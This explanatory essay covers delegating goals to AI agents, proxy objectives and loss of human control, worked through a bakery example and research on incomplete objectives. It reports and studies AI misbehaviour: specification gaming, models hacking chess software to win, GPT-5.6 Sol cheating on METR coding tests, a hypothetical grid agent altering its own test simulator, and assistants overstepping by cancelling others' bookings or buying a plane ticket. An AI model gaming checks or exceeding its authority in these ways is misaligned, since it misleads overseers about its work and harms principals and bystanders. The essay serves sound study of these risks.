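# Delegating goals to AI systems and the loss of human awareness and agency

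## What is handed over when a goal is delegated

Delegating a goal means telling someone what outcome to bring about and leaving them to choose the means. People have long done this with employees, lawyers and builders. They now also do it with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and can search the web, run other programs, send messages and spend money. Someone who used to give a computer a series of commands can instead describe the result they want to an agent in one sentence. Economists call the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts the *principal*, and the word also applies to people who instruct software.

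An agent may follow the wording of an instruction even when it differs from what the principal intended. The principal may also gradually stop knowing what happens on their behalf, lose the skill to judge it, or lose the power to change it. How serious these problems are depends on what the principal hands over to the system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegation in this sense ranges from giving a system a job barely more complicated than a subroutine to letting an agent pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission.

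### Four levels of delegation

A household that buys its food through an AI assistant could hand over any of four things.

| What the principal hands over | Instruction | What the principal still decides | What the principal still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | "Send this order." | The goods, the shop, the price and the moment | Everything except whether the order went through |
| A task with a fixed method | "Every Friday, reorder whatever is missing from this list, from this shop." | The purpose and the rule | What the assistant does in general, though not what it bought last Friday |
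| A goal with free choice of means | "Keep the kitchen stocked." | The outcome, plus any limits they think to mention, such as a budget or an allergy | The goal as they worded it, and whether the shelves are full |
| The choice of which goals to pursue | "Look after the household." | Whether to keep the arrangement going | Whatever the assistant reports or they happen to notice |

A householder who delegates a fixed method instead of a single step gives up some attention to the task but little else. If the family goes away for a fortnight, unneeded milk keeps arriving, but anyone who remembers the rule can still work out what the assistant is doing. Once the assistant chooses the means, knowing the instruction is no longer enough. The assistant might switch to a cheaper supplier, sign up for a subscription, or buy a month's worth of everything because bulk orders rarely run out, and the shelves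 would look equally full in each case. An instruction to maximise cake deliveries also fixes a result and leaves the means open.

An assistant told to "look after the household" might conclude that the family should spend less on food and more on insulating the roof. The family may well approve, but they did not choose this and may not even know that there was a choice.

The levels measure authority, not the amount of work. A payroll program that pays ten thousand people by a fixed rule does a lot of work but decides almost nothing. People seem to grasp this difference without help. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should keep the consequential decisions. Trust and money influenced their answers, as did how much they valued taking part in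 an activity.

Principals do not always know which level they are on, because the wording of an instruction sets the level, whatever they had in mind. "Send this order" leaves nothing to decide, but "Sort out lunch for the meeting", which sounds like an equally small errand, lets the agent choose the menu, supplier and price, and decide who counts as attending. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that because agents interpret vague and under-specified instructions, their users also give away considerable authority over how the work gets done.

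Whether people ever hand over the choice of goals is more contested. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, describes a similar ladder, in which the agent takes on responsibility first for execution, then for forming tasks, then for breaking a goal into sub-goals, and finally for interpreting the goal. The human owns the goal at every stage. That seems right as a view of who should answer for the goal, but it is less convincing as a description of what happens, because whoever interprets "look after the household" decides much of what the goal is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that fully autonomous agents would have to make moral decisions, and that people may never permit this.

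Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, that humans still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, while the agents can choose sub-goals and plans. So in the typical case today, a person gives an agent a goal such as "keep the kitchen stocked" and the agent works out how to meet it.

### Why people delegate ends and not steps

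Chai and Railton argue that solving a problem requires not only understanding the goal but also working out the plans and sub-goals that lead to it and putting them into action. Users often cannot specify all of these in advance, especially when the situation is uncertain. Chai and Railton's main example is the driverless taxi. It could never serve the general public if passengers had to specify every action on the way to their destination, and it cannot stop to consult them before it swerves. The passenger therefore supplies a goal and perhaps some constraints, and the vehicle plans and carries out the actions needed to reach it.

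Their household example shows how much a goal can leave unstated. A robot told to keep a family stocked with food has to learn what the family eats and when, check the fridge and cupboards, move the jars that block its view, read the best-before dates, work out what is missing, find a seller, order, and put the delivery away. Adults do not experience this as a plan with many parts, so most would never think to write the parts down.

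A more ambitious argument is that freedom over means can produce better means. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made entirely novel moves. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton draw the general lesson that a learning system gets more feedback the wider its scope for action. But board games suit this argument because their goal is exact and their rules determine who has won, whereas no such rules exist for judging whether a kitchen is well run.

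The same paper notes that autonomy in carrying out a task reduces human control and oversight, and that an agent's ability to form sub-goals nobody specified is both useful and risky. The benefit is hard to separate from the loss of control, because delegating a goal is mainly useful when the principal cannot list every step, and so cannot check the steps beforehand.

### Agency, awareness and the sense of agency

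"Agency" has a technical sense for systems and a more familiar one for people. Chai and Railton treat agency in the technical sense as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning when outcomes differ from expectations, and doing all of this more or less independently. On this view, even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. *Human agency*, which a principal might lose, is people's actual ability to choose, change and reach their goals.

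*Awareness* is the principal's knowledge of which goal a system is pursuing, how, and to whose detriment. Economists have studied its absence for decades as the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies their categories to AI. In *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe whether the agent's actions serve them. For example, the householder never sees whether the assistant compared prices or took the first offer. In *hidden information*, the principal cannot fully assess the agent beforehand, for example how well it spots an allergen in a list of ingredients. A third difficulty, *non-verifiability*, remains even when both sides saw what happened, because a court or regulator may be unable to confirm it.

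LaCroix also argues that a system with a perfectly specified objective could still fail its principal because nobody can effectively monitor or verify what it produces. Human awareness therefore needs its own protection, even when the system has the right goal.

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of being in control, which psychologists distinguish from actual control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Skinner's 1996 framework, which distinguishes objective control, subjective control and experiences of control.

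Three cases show how awareness, agency and the sense of agency differ. A passenger asleep in a driverless taxi has no awareness of the route but keeps their agency, since they can wake up and name another destination. If they are awake and watching on a map as the car heads the wrong way, but the button for changing the destination has stopped working, they are aware of where they are going but have no agency over it. An office worker who turns a thermostat dial that the building manager disconnected years ago feels in control of the temperature but is not, which is the simplest case of a misleading sense of agency.

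### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues argue that people who write about losing control of AI seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Under this definition, aiming to travel faster than light is not control because the goal is not plausible. Winning the lottery honestly is possible, but nobody can do it reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

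They call whoever sets a goal an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to reach it a *system*. A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes trucks, schedules, bonuses and drivers. Each driver is also an entity, with goals of their own. An AI agent can also count as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. Being in control then has four requirements.

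The entity must be able to set goals and revise them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change the route, book a later flight, or give up the trip after hearing of extreme weather at the destination. Each change revises a lower-level goal to protect a higher-level one, whereas a tourist who refuses to leave the planned route loses both the flight and the holiday.

The system needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. A thermostat with a heater is the standard example. A loop can also act on other systems, as when the company checks how its drivers are doing and adjusts their incentives. This outer loop is the one to worry about for someone who has delegated a goal. For example, a householder whose assistant monitors the cupboards has to monitor the assistant.

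*Requisite variety*, a term from the cyberneticist Ashby's 1956 work, means having enough capacity to counteract whatever happens in the environment. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard, and even a powerful one will fail if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, because a powerful heater is no help if someone has set it never to run at full power.

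Finally, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole. Two goals are aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned when it puts the other at risk. Otherwise they are irrelevant to each other. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings is irrelevant to the delivery company's goals. The wish to earn a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address can be misaligned with them, because a driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel.

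The last two requirements conflict. Every rule that keeps drivers in line with the company also rules out responses they might need when something goes wrong. A delivery company therefore rarely gives drivers unlimited discretion, while a company that employs people to solve complex problems may fail to achieve its larger aims if it supervises them too closely. Every instruction to an AI agent involves the same tradeoff. "Keep the kitchen stocked, but only from this shop and never above this price" is safer than "Keep the kitchen stocked", but more likely to leave the cupboard empty.

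Chin and colleagues also rank goals in a hierarchy. At the top are *ideals*, which answer the large "why" questions. Below them are *strategic* goals, which are long-term and hard to prove wrong when they are set, then better-defined *tactical* goals, and finally *operational* goals, which are procedural and usually easy to check. A goal's rank depends on the person and the circumstances. Hiring a driver is an operational matter for the company but may be a strategic one for the driver. In a famine, finding food moves from the bottom of the hierarchy towards the top.

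The four levels of delegation fit this fairly well. "Send this order" hands over an operational action. "Keep the kitchen stocked" also hands over tactical choices, and "look after the household" extends to strategic ones, where mistakes take longest to show. Some organisations may already delegate at this level. Chin and colleagues say that companies increasingly take their stated objectives from AI-generated strategic plans, which tend to favour revenue growth, cost reduction and market share because these are easy to measure.

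An entity can delegate a goal and still control it. The paper expresses this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system available for which the answer is yes. Control is assessed separately for each goal, so an entity can control a goal without controlling all of its sub-goals. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding how its drivers take each corner.

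The account leaves two gaps that matter for delegation. The first concerns awareness. In a control loop, the goal determines what is worth sensing, so a company that cares only about punctual parcels has no reason, on this account, to find out whether its drivers are exhausted. It can fully control its deliveries without knowing how they affect its drivers. The second is that Chin and colleagues let the entity and its context determine what counts as plausible and reliable, so a person could stay in control by wanting less. The account partly addresses this by counting it as a loss of control when lower-level goals stop serving higher ones, but that works only as long as the higher goals stay the same.

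### Losing control when nothing else gains it

If control is an ability to set and reach goals, it can disappear without passing to anyone else, unlike power over something, which one party usually gains when another loses it. A truck driver who has a heart attack at the wheel loses control of the truck, and nobody else acquires it.

Chin and colleagues apply this to AI through each of their four requirements. In the case of variety, generative AI has made it easy to fabricate evidence, which is still hard to check. A court with more fakes than it can examine loses some of its ability to reach sound verdicts. This happens because the court's environment has become more demanding than it can handle, even though no AI system runs the court or is trying to.

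A case closer to delegation is one in which an organisation can't reset the goals of an AI system it bought at great expense. It would now like different goals, but replacing the system costs too much, or the process has become so automated that nobody can practically stop it. The system does exactly what its owners asked for and has gained nothing since they installed it, yet they can no longer change its goals. This case is hypothetical, but the difficulty of replacing ageing payroll systems makes it plausible.

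Most writing about AI uses "loss of control" differently, to mean that people fail to constrain the AI system itself. Somani and colleagues (2025), whom Chin and colleagues quote, describe situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Others describe systems that operate outside human control or actively undermine it, and several AI companies have included related concerns in their safety policies. This usage has the practical advantage of giving engineers things to look for in a particular system, such as deception, self-preservation or the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Chin and colleagues define the term so broadly that missing a train counts, to some extent, as losing control, and they accept that consequence.

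Both usages of "loss of control" cover a runaway AI system, which, in the terms of Chin and colleagues, would flood the environment with more disturbance than any human institution could absorb. In less extreme cases, either kind of loss can occur without the other. If an obedient assistant has run a family's kitchen for so long that nobody remembers how to change its instructions, the family has lost some control by the broader definition but none by the usual one. If an agent evades its monitors for an hour and does no damage, that is a loss of control in the usual sense. By the broader definition, its owners may have lost nothing, unless keeping the agent under watch was one of their goals, as it presumably would be for most owners.

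## How an instruction to maximise cake deliveries goes wrong

A bakery connects an AI agent to its order book, supplier accounts, staff rota and delivery van, and tells it to maximise the number of cakes delivered per day. The owner wants a thriving business. The number of cakes delivered is a *proxy* for that, a measurable stand-in for what the principal (here, the owner) wants. The agent is an *optimiser*, a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on its objective. The bakery is made up, but putting figures on it makes it possible to work out when delivering more cakes stops serving the owner's interests.

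### When more deliveries are worth less

Suppose each cake brings in £10 after ingredients, and the cost of waste, complaints and tired staff grows with the square of the number delivered. Twenty cakes a day then cause £20 of such trouble, and two hundred cause £2,000. If the bakery delivers *n* cakes, the real value of the day to the owner, in pounds, is

V(n) = 10n − 0.05n²

| Cakes delivered | Income | Waste, complaints and tired staff | Real value |
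|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | £800 | £320 | £480 |
| 100 | £1,000 | £500 | £500 |
| 120 | £1,200 | £720 | £480 |
| 200 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| 300 | £3,000 | £4,500 | −£1,500 |

Profit is highest at 100 deliveries a day, where another cake costs about as much as it earns. Given the same instruction, a weak agent that can manage only 80 deliveries comes within £20 of the maximum daily profit, while a more capable one that reaches 200 makes no profit. At 300, the bakery loses £1,500 a day.

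The bakery's dashboard shows the number of deliveries, so the day with 300 looks like its best ever. The day with 120 deliveries is worth the same to the owner as the day with 80, but the dashboard shows it as a 50% improvement.

A trial period would not necessarily help. If the owner tests the agent at 40, 60 and 80 deliveries, the real value rises too, from £320 to £420 to £480. The shrinking gains are a warning, but the owner would notice them only by calculating the real value, which the proxy is meant to make unnecessary.

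### What counts as a cake

The curve applies only if the cakes and the customers stay the same as deliveries increase, which the instruction doesn't require. The agent could replace a large cake that serves twelve with twelve cupcakes and multiply its count by twelve. It could send cakes to past customers who didn't ask for any, including some who are on holiday. It could turn down a wedding cake that takes up the oven all afternoon and counts as one delivery, or stop baking bread, which doesn't count at all.

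The people who lose their bread or their wedding cake may never have dealt with the agent. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a similar case involving a real AI assistant, which a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software didn't enforce the limits it displayed on how far ahead people could book, and booked beyond them. When the user asked to be moved up a waitlist, the assistant cancelled another person's reservation without being told to. Zhu's account is short and doesn't identify the assistant, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

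The obvious reply is that the bakery's owner can try wording the instruction more precisely. A LessWrong post, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, discusses this idea using the best-known story of this kind, in which a superintelligent AI asked for as many paperclips as possible turns the world and the stars into paperclips. The post objects that the story makes the AI sound like an evil genie that might have done exactly what its user wanted if he had been more precise.

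### Three attempts to repair the instruction

The simplest repair is a cap: deliver as many cakes as possible, up to 100. If nothing else changes, this works, and the owner makes £500 a day. But the owner has to know the curve to pick 100, and the curve can change. If two bakers are off sick and the strain on everyone else doubles the hidden costs, the real value becomes 10n − 0.1n². The best number is then 50 cakes, worth £250, and an agent that still delivers 100 makes nothing. The cap also doesn't solve the problem with the cupcakes.

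The owner could also charge the agent for complaints. Suppose that waste, complaints and tired staff each account for a third of the hidden costs, and that the owner prices complaints exactly right. The agent now maximises 10n − (0.05/3)n², which peaks at 300 deliveries. It records a profit of £1,500 on a day when the owner loses £1,500. If the owner also prices waste correctly, the agent settles on 150 deliveries, which are worth £375 to the owner after all the costs. That is less than the weak agent earned with no repair, even though only one of the three costs is still missing.

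These figures also depend on the agent reducing complaints by giving people less to complain about. It could instead make the complaints form harder to find, or favour customers who never complain.

The owner might add that the agent should deliver only what customers have ordered. This stops the surprise cakes on doorsteps, but the agent can still influence what people order, for example by selling below cost or by signing customers up to a weekly cake unless they untick a box. If 300 people place genuine orders, filling them all still loses £1,500.

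An agent under all three rules would do much less damage than the original one, but it would still have no reason to give the staff a lunch break. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) concede in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once they have spotted it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

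They describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The tests were meant to catch this kind of behaviour, but the agent treated them as another score to raise.

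The LessWrong page *Unforeseen maximum* explains how careful people make this mistake. Someone considers the options they can think of, notices that the good ones score highest on a simple criterion, and concludes that a system maximising the criterion will do something good. But a bad option they never imagined may score higher still. In the page's example, an AI that is supposed to produce smiles converts all the matter it can reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. Similarly, an owner who forbids surprise deliveries prevents only a problem they foresaw, and the next problem will probably be a different one.

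### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is now known as Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces this wording to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities.

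The bakery's delivery count can stop being a good measure in two ways. The count may stay accurate while more deliveries start to reduce profit, as they do above 100. Or the count may have tracked profit for ordinary cakes until the agent began counting cupcakes as cakes. These problems need different remedies, because counting cupcakes separately would expose the substitution but would not help the overworked staff.

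Goodhart's law is too general to help the owner decide whether to use the agent. Below 100 deliveries, the count was still an adequate measure even though it was the target. It would be more useful to know when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm, and how much.

### A theorem about what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem in a simplified world where a person cares about *L* attributes. In the bakery, these might be cakes delivered, rest for the staff, ingredients saved and bread for the regulars, so *L* is four. The person's utility *U* measures how good a state of the world is for them, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The model represents limited resources as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on each state *s*, where more of any attribute raises C. The agent's objective includes only *J* of the attributes, with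 *J* smaller than *L*, and the agent keeps changing the world until it has pushed that objective as high as it can go.

The first result is that if the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if the staff still had any rest left to lose, the agent could cut it and use the extra hours to bake more cakes, so it could not yet have reached its maximum.

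This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level of rest may be tolerable if the law guarantees the staff a decent night's sleep and the agent can't get round it. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility must eventually fall below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, which here means roughly that it can't stretch off to infinity. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, the result applies whichever attributes the objective includes and however the agent maximises it. Without the compactness condition, there is no such guarantee.

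Diminishing returns are enough to meet the compactness condition, given some further assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never increases and eventually shrinks towards zero. Each attribute must also contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and every extra unit must use at least some minimum of resources.

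Their worked example is a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and scores each one and adds the scores together. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to about 14.1, but the designer's total falls from 20 to the same figure. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the process from a starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rose at first, then levelled off and fell. They found that optimising any pair of attributes eventually led to a loss.

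The theorem's assumptions don't fit a bakery perfectly. In the model, more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others. But exhausted bakers drop trays, so even an agent that counts only cakes has a reason to let them rest, up to a point. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues its objective to the very end and that nobody revises the objective. So although every instruction people give is incomplete, the theorem doesn't show that every one does net harm in practice.

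Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to look for remedies. If the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain, but it would have to protect many things that nobody wrote down. Alternatively, people could revise the objective at regular intervals. This achieves nothing against the worst imaginable agent, because it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe move is to switch it off immediately.

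People can do better with an agent that gives something up only when doing so raises its score. They can then name the attributes that matter most at the moment and choose new ones as circumstances change. The bakery, for example, could have the agent pursue deliveries while the van is half empty and then switch it to the staff's rest. This is guaranteed to improve things only while the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and only until the most important attributes matter equally. In theory, combining regular revision with protection for everything unmentioned reaches the best possible state, but both are hard to build.

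### How much the owner would have to specify

A sufficiently detailed objective would remove the problem, so Marklund and colleagues ask how much detail that would take. Their results cover *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on the outcomes of an agent's actions, not on the actions themselves. Examples include "maximise cake deliveries" and a reward for curing cancer by whatever method works.

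They measure detail in bits of information about what the designer really wants. In simplified form, their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here *D* grows with the difficulty of picking out a single safe outcome, and *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. Dividing by *p* accounts for the chance that the agent can't reach a given safe outcome. The objective therefore has to work like a long contingency plan, with another safe outcome ready whenever one fails. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. If the objective contains less information than the bound requires, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will, on average, do worse than the safety threshold.

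The weakest assumption is that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A new employee who hears that the owner hates wasting sponge cake can guess the owner's opinion on wasting éclairs. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the numbers stay enormous, but they still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. An agent that can infer unstated wishes from a few examples might need far less. Whether current systems already understand what people mean is an empirical question.

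Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result in the same model, which they call Goldilocks' law. Random or very simple behaviour is harmless in their setting. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, and it would need training to accomplish anything, good or bad. An agent is useful when its capability is somewhere between this robot's and a ruinous level. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some degree of restraint on the agent will do better than the starting point, as long as some of the equally good uninformed choices could turn out better than others. The bakery has a similar curve, with a good day at 80 deliveries and a terrible one at 300. The proof doesn't identify the right degree of restraint, and an owner who has never seen the curve can't identify it either.

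### Wiener's bottle factory

The closest published forerunner of the bakery is a bottle factory imagined by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, describes a factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The article is the usual starting point for this warning about learning machines, though Wiener drew on older stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment for his son's death.

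Wiener concluded that people who can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was worried about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the information to step in. He compared their position to that of a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly well but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. An owner with an off switch and a dashboard that counts only cakes is in much the same position.

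The bakery's figures show how much a delay can cost. Suppose the agent makes 80 deliveries on the day before the owner stops paying attention, then adds 20 a day until it reaches 300. If the owner works out the real value every evening, they will see it fall from £500 to £480 on the second day and can intervene when the mistake has cost £20. If they wait thirty days to check, the bakery will have lost £30,700 overall. By then the agent will have been making 300 deliveries a day for almost three weeks, with record figures on the dashboard.

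Wiener already had a learning machine in mind. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He feared that commanders would train similar machines on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine could win on points at the expense of the country's survival.

### One cake in a working restaurant

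The bakery's owner never meant deliveries to be the only thing that mattered, and a human employee would have known this without a rule. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer an explanation of where such unstated limits come from in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. An agent wants a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps with another goal.

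They first imagine someone whose only goal in the universe is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the person has no cocoa powder, and has to buy some without melting the oven, which is still needed to bake the cake. Buying cocoa is only one part of a larger plan, so it comes with limits that nobody needs to spell out.

Now suppose the baker is a chef whose terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want, so he should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging equipment. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so he should put leftover eggs back where colleagues will look for them. Almost everyone in the kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this cake might grab all of these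 in advance, but one who cares about the restaurant has a reason to leave them available and perhaps to wipe down a counter for somebody else.

An agent that treated cake deliveries as a way to serve the bakery would leave oven time for the bread and tell the staff about changes to the rota, without needing a separate rule for each. This looks better than a longer list of prohibitions, because the limits follow from the reason for the task and can cover situations the owner never considered.

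These limits cover only what affects the shared goal, though. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their chef might happily make life harder for a taxi driver in another city. Likewise, an agent that pursues the bakery's success has no particular reason to care about neighbours woken by the delivery van at five in the morning, unless they complain or buy cakes.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that an agent avoid interfering, anywhere in the world, with whatever is useful for many goals, such as money or space. They also suggest doing without terminal goals altogether. They argue that such an agent would be broadly *corrigible*, meaning that it would keep its actions visible and would not get in the way of people who wanted to change course. This is a research proposal, and they report no experiments. It also seems better suited to protecting resources than to protecting things people value for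 themselves, such as sleeping late on a Sunday, which isn't useful for many other goals.

### OpenAI's chocolate cake

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, also uses a chocolate cake as an example, but to illustrate what agents are good for. A user asks a personal assistant to "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight". Without overreaching, the assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered to the door with a printed recipe.

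Unlike the bakery's, this request concerns a single cake, expires at the end of the evening, and includes the word "good". Once the ingredients and recipe have arrived, the assistant has little to gain by doing more. It still has considerable freedom in how it gets them, since the user lets it choose the shops and brands.

Shavit and colleagues do describe an overreaching agent in a separate hypothetical. A user who is not in Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The agent's mistake is choosing an absurd means to a modest goal, rather than maximising a number. This mistake is also much easier to recognise than the bakery's, because a plane ticket looks out of place on a grocery bill, while 300 deliveries could be mistaken for strong sales. Shavit and colleagues note that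 several parties could have prevented the purchase. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have made it ask for approval before acting, the user could have kept control of the purchasing, and even the airline could have required a human's consent.

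## Whether current AI systems still take instructions literally

Anyone who hears a bakery owner say "deliver as many cakes as you can" understands that the owner doesn't want to go bankrupt. Language models seem to understand this too. They learn from a lot of text in which people make loose requests and others respond sensibly, and a model asked what the owner meant will probably mention profit, customers and staff. So the natural objection to the cake story is that it describes an obsolete kind of machine. A simple program built to maximise deliveries might deliver 300 cakes a day at a loss, but a system clever enough to run a bakery should also understand the request. If so, delegating goals should get safer as systems become more capable.

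People who tell such stories often invite this objection. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares AI agents to genies that grant wishes literally, and suggests that an agent told to "eliminate poverty" might eliminate the poor. Its real examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash and YouTube's recommender system, which promoted controversy because this maximised engagement. But these systems can't have misread a sentence, because their designers gave them quantities to maximise instead of written instructions.

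The reply to the objection is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. A student who copies someone else's homework usually knows the teacher wanted them to learn the material. If understanding an intention is enough to make a system follow it, capable systems should fail mainly when an instruction is ambiguous, and clearer wording should prevent those failures. If it isn't, they will sometimes break rules they can state correctly.

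### Three different failures

Discussions of this question often run together three failures that have different remedies.

| Failure | What it would look like in the bakery | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the words | The agent believes the owner really wants 300 deliveries a day | Clearer instructions, or a model that understands people better |
| Pursuing the score | The agent can tell that the owner wants a profitable business, but its training rewarded high counts, so it sends cupcakes | Different training, or a score that is harder to raise dishonestly |
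| Exceeding the authorised scope | The agent borrows money in the bakery's name to buy a second van, though the owner only let it manage deliveries | Firm limits on what it can do, and training to ask first |

The score may be one that shaped the model during training or one that it is trying to raise in a test. An agent may also exceed its authority to raise a score. Classifying such a case by what caused the behaviour makes sense, because a remedy has to change that cause.

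### From toy robots to chess

*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), is the best-known early account of score-chasing. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The researchers had collected around 60 examples, many from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

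Designers wanted one agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Another agent, in a boat-racing game, got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A third agent learned from human judges, who were supposed to reward it for grasping an object. It hovered between the object and the camera so that it appeared to have succeeded.

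All of these agents were pursuing a score. They had no concept of stacking or racing to compare with their reward, so we can't tell from them whether a system that understands the task would behave better. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that when the objective is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Greater capability can therefore make score-chasing worse, even if it makes a system less likely to misread instructions.

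*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025, revised February 2026) cites a chess experiment as a recent case of the same behaviour. This experiment comes closer to testing the objection. Experimenters told language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. Once the models inferred that the opponent was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register wins. This also looks like score-chasing, because the models seem to have known the difference between legal play and cheating. A defender of the objection could still reply that "win" doesn't literally mean "win by legal moves".

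### When cheating changes the result

That reply is harder to make about more recent tests, whose rules prohibited some of the shortcuts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

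METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answers.

Its estimated ability depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

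This is score-chasing, at least where the model used strategies that the task disallowed. A principal who saw only which tasks the model had passed could miss this and believe the 270-hour figure, much as the bakery's owner sees 300 deliveries and thinks business is booming. But METR adds that the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so some of the problem may still lie in the instructions.

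METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

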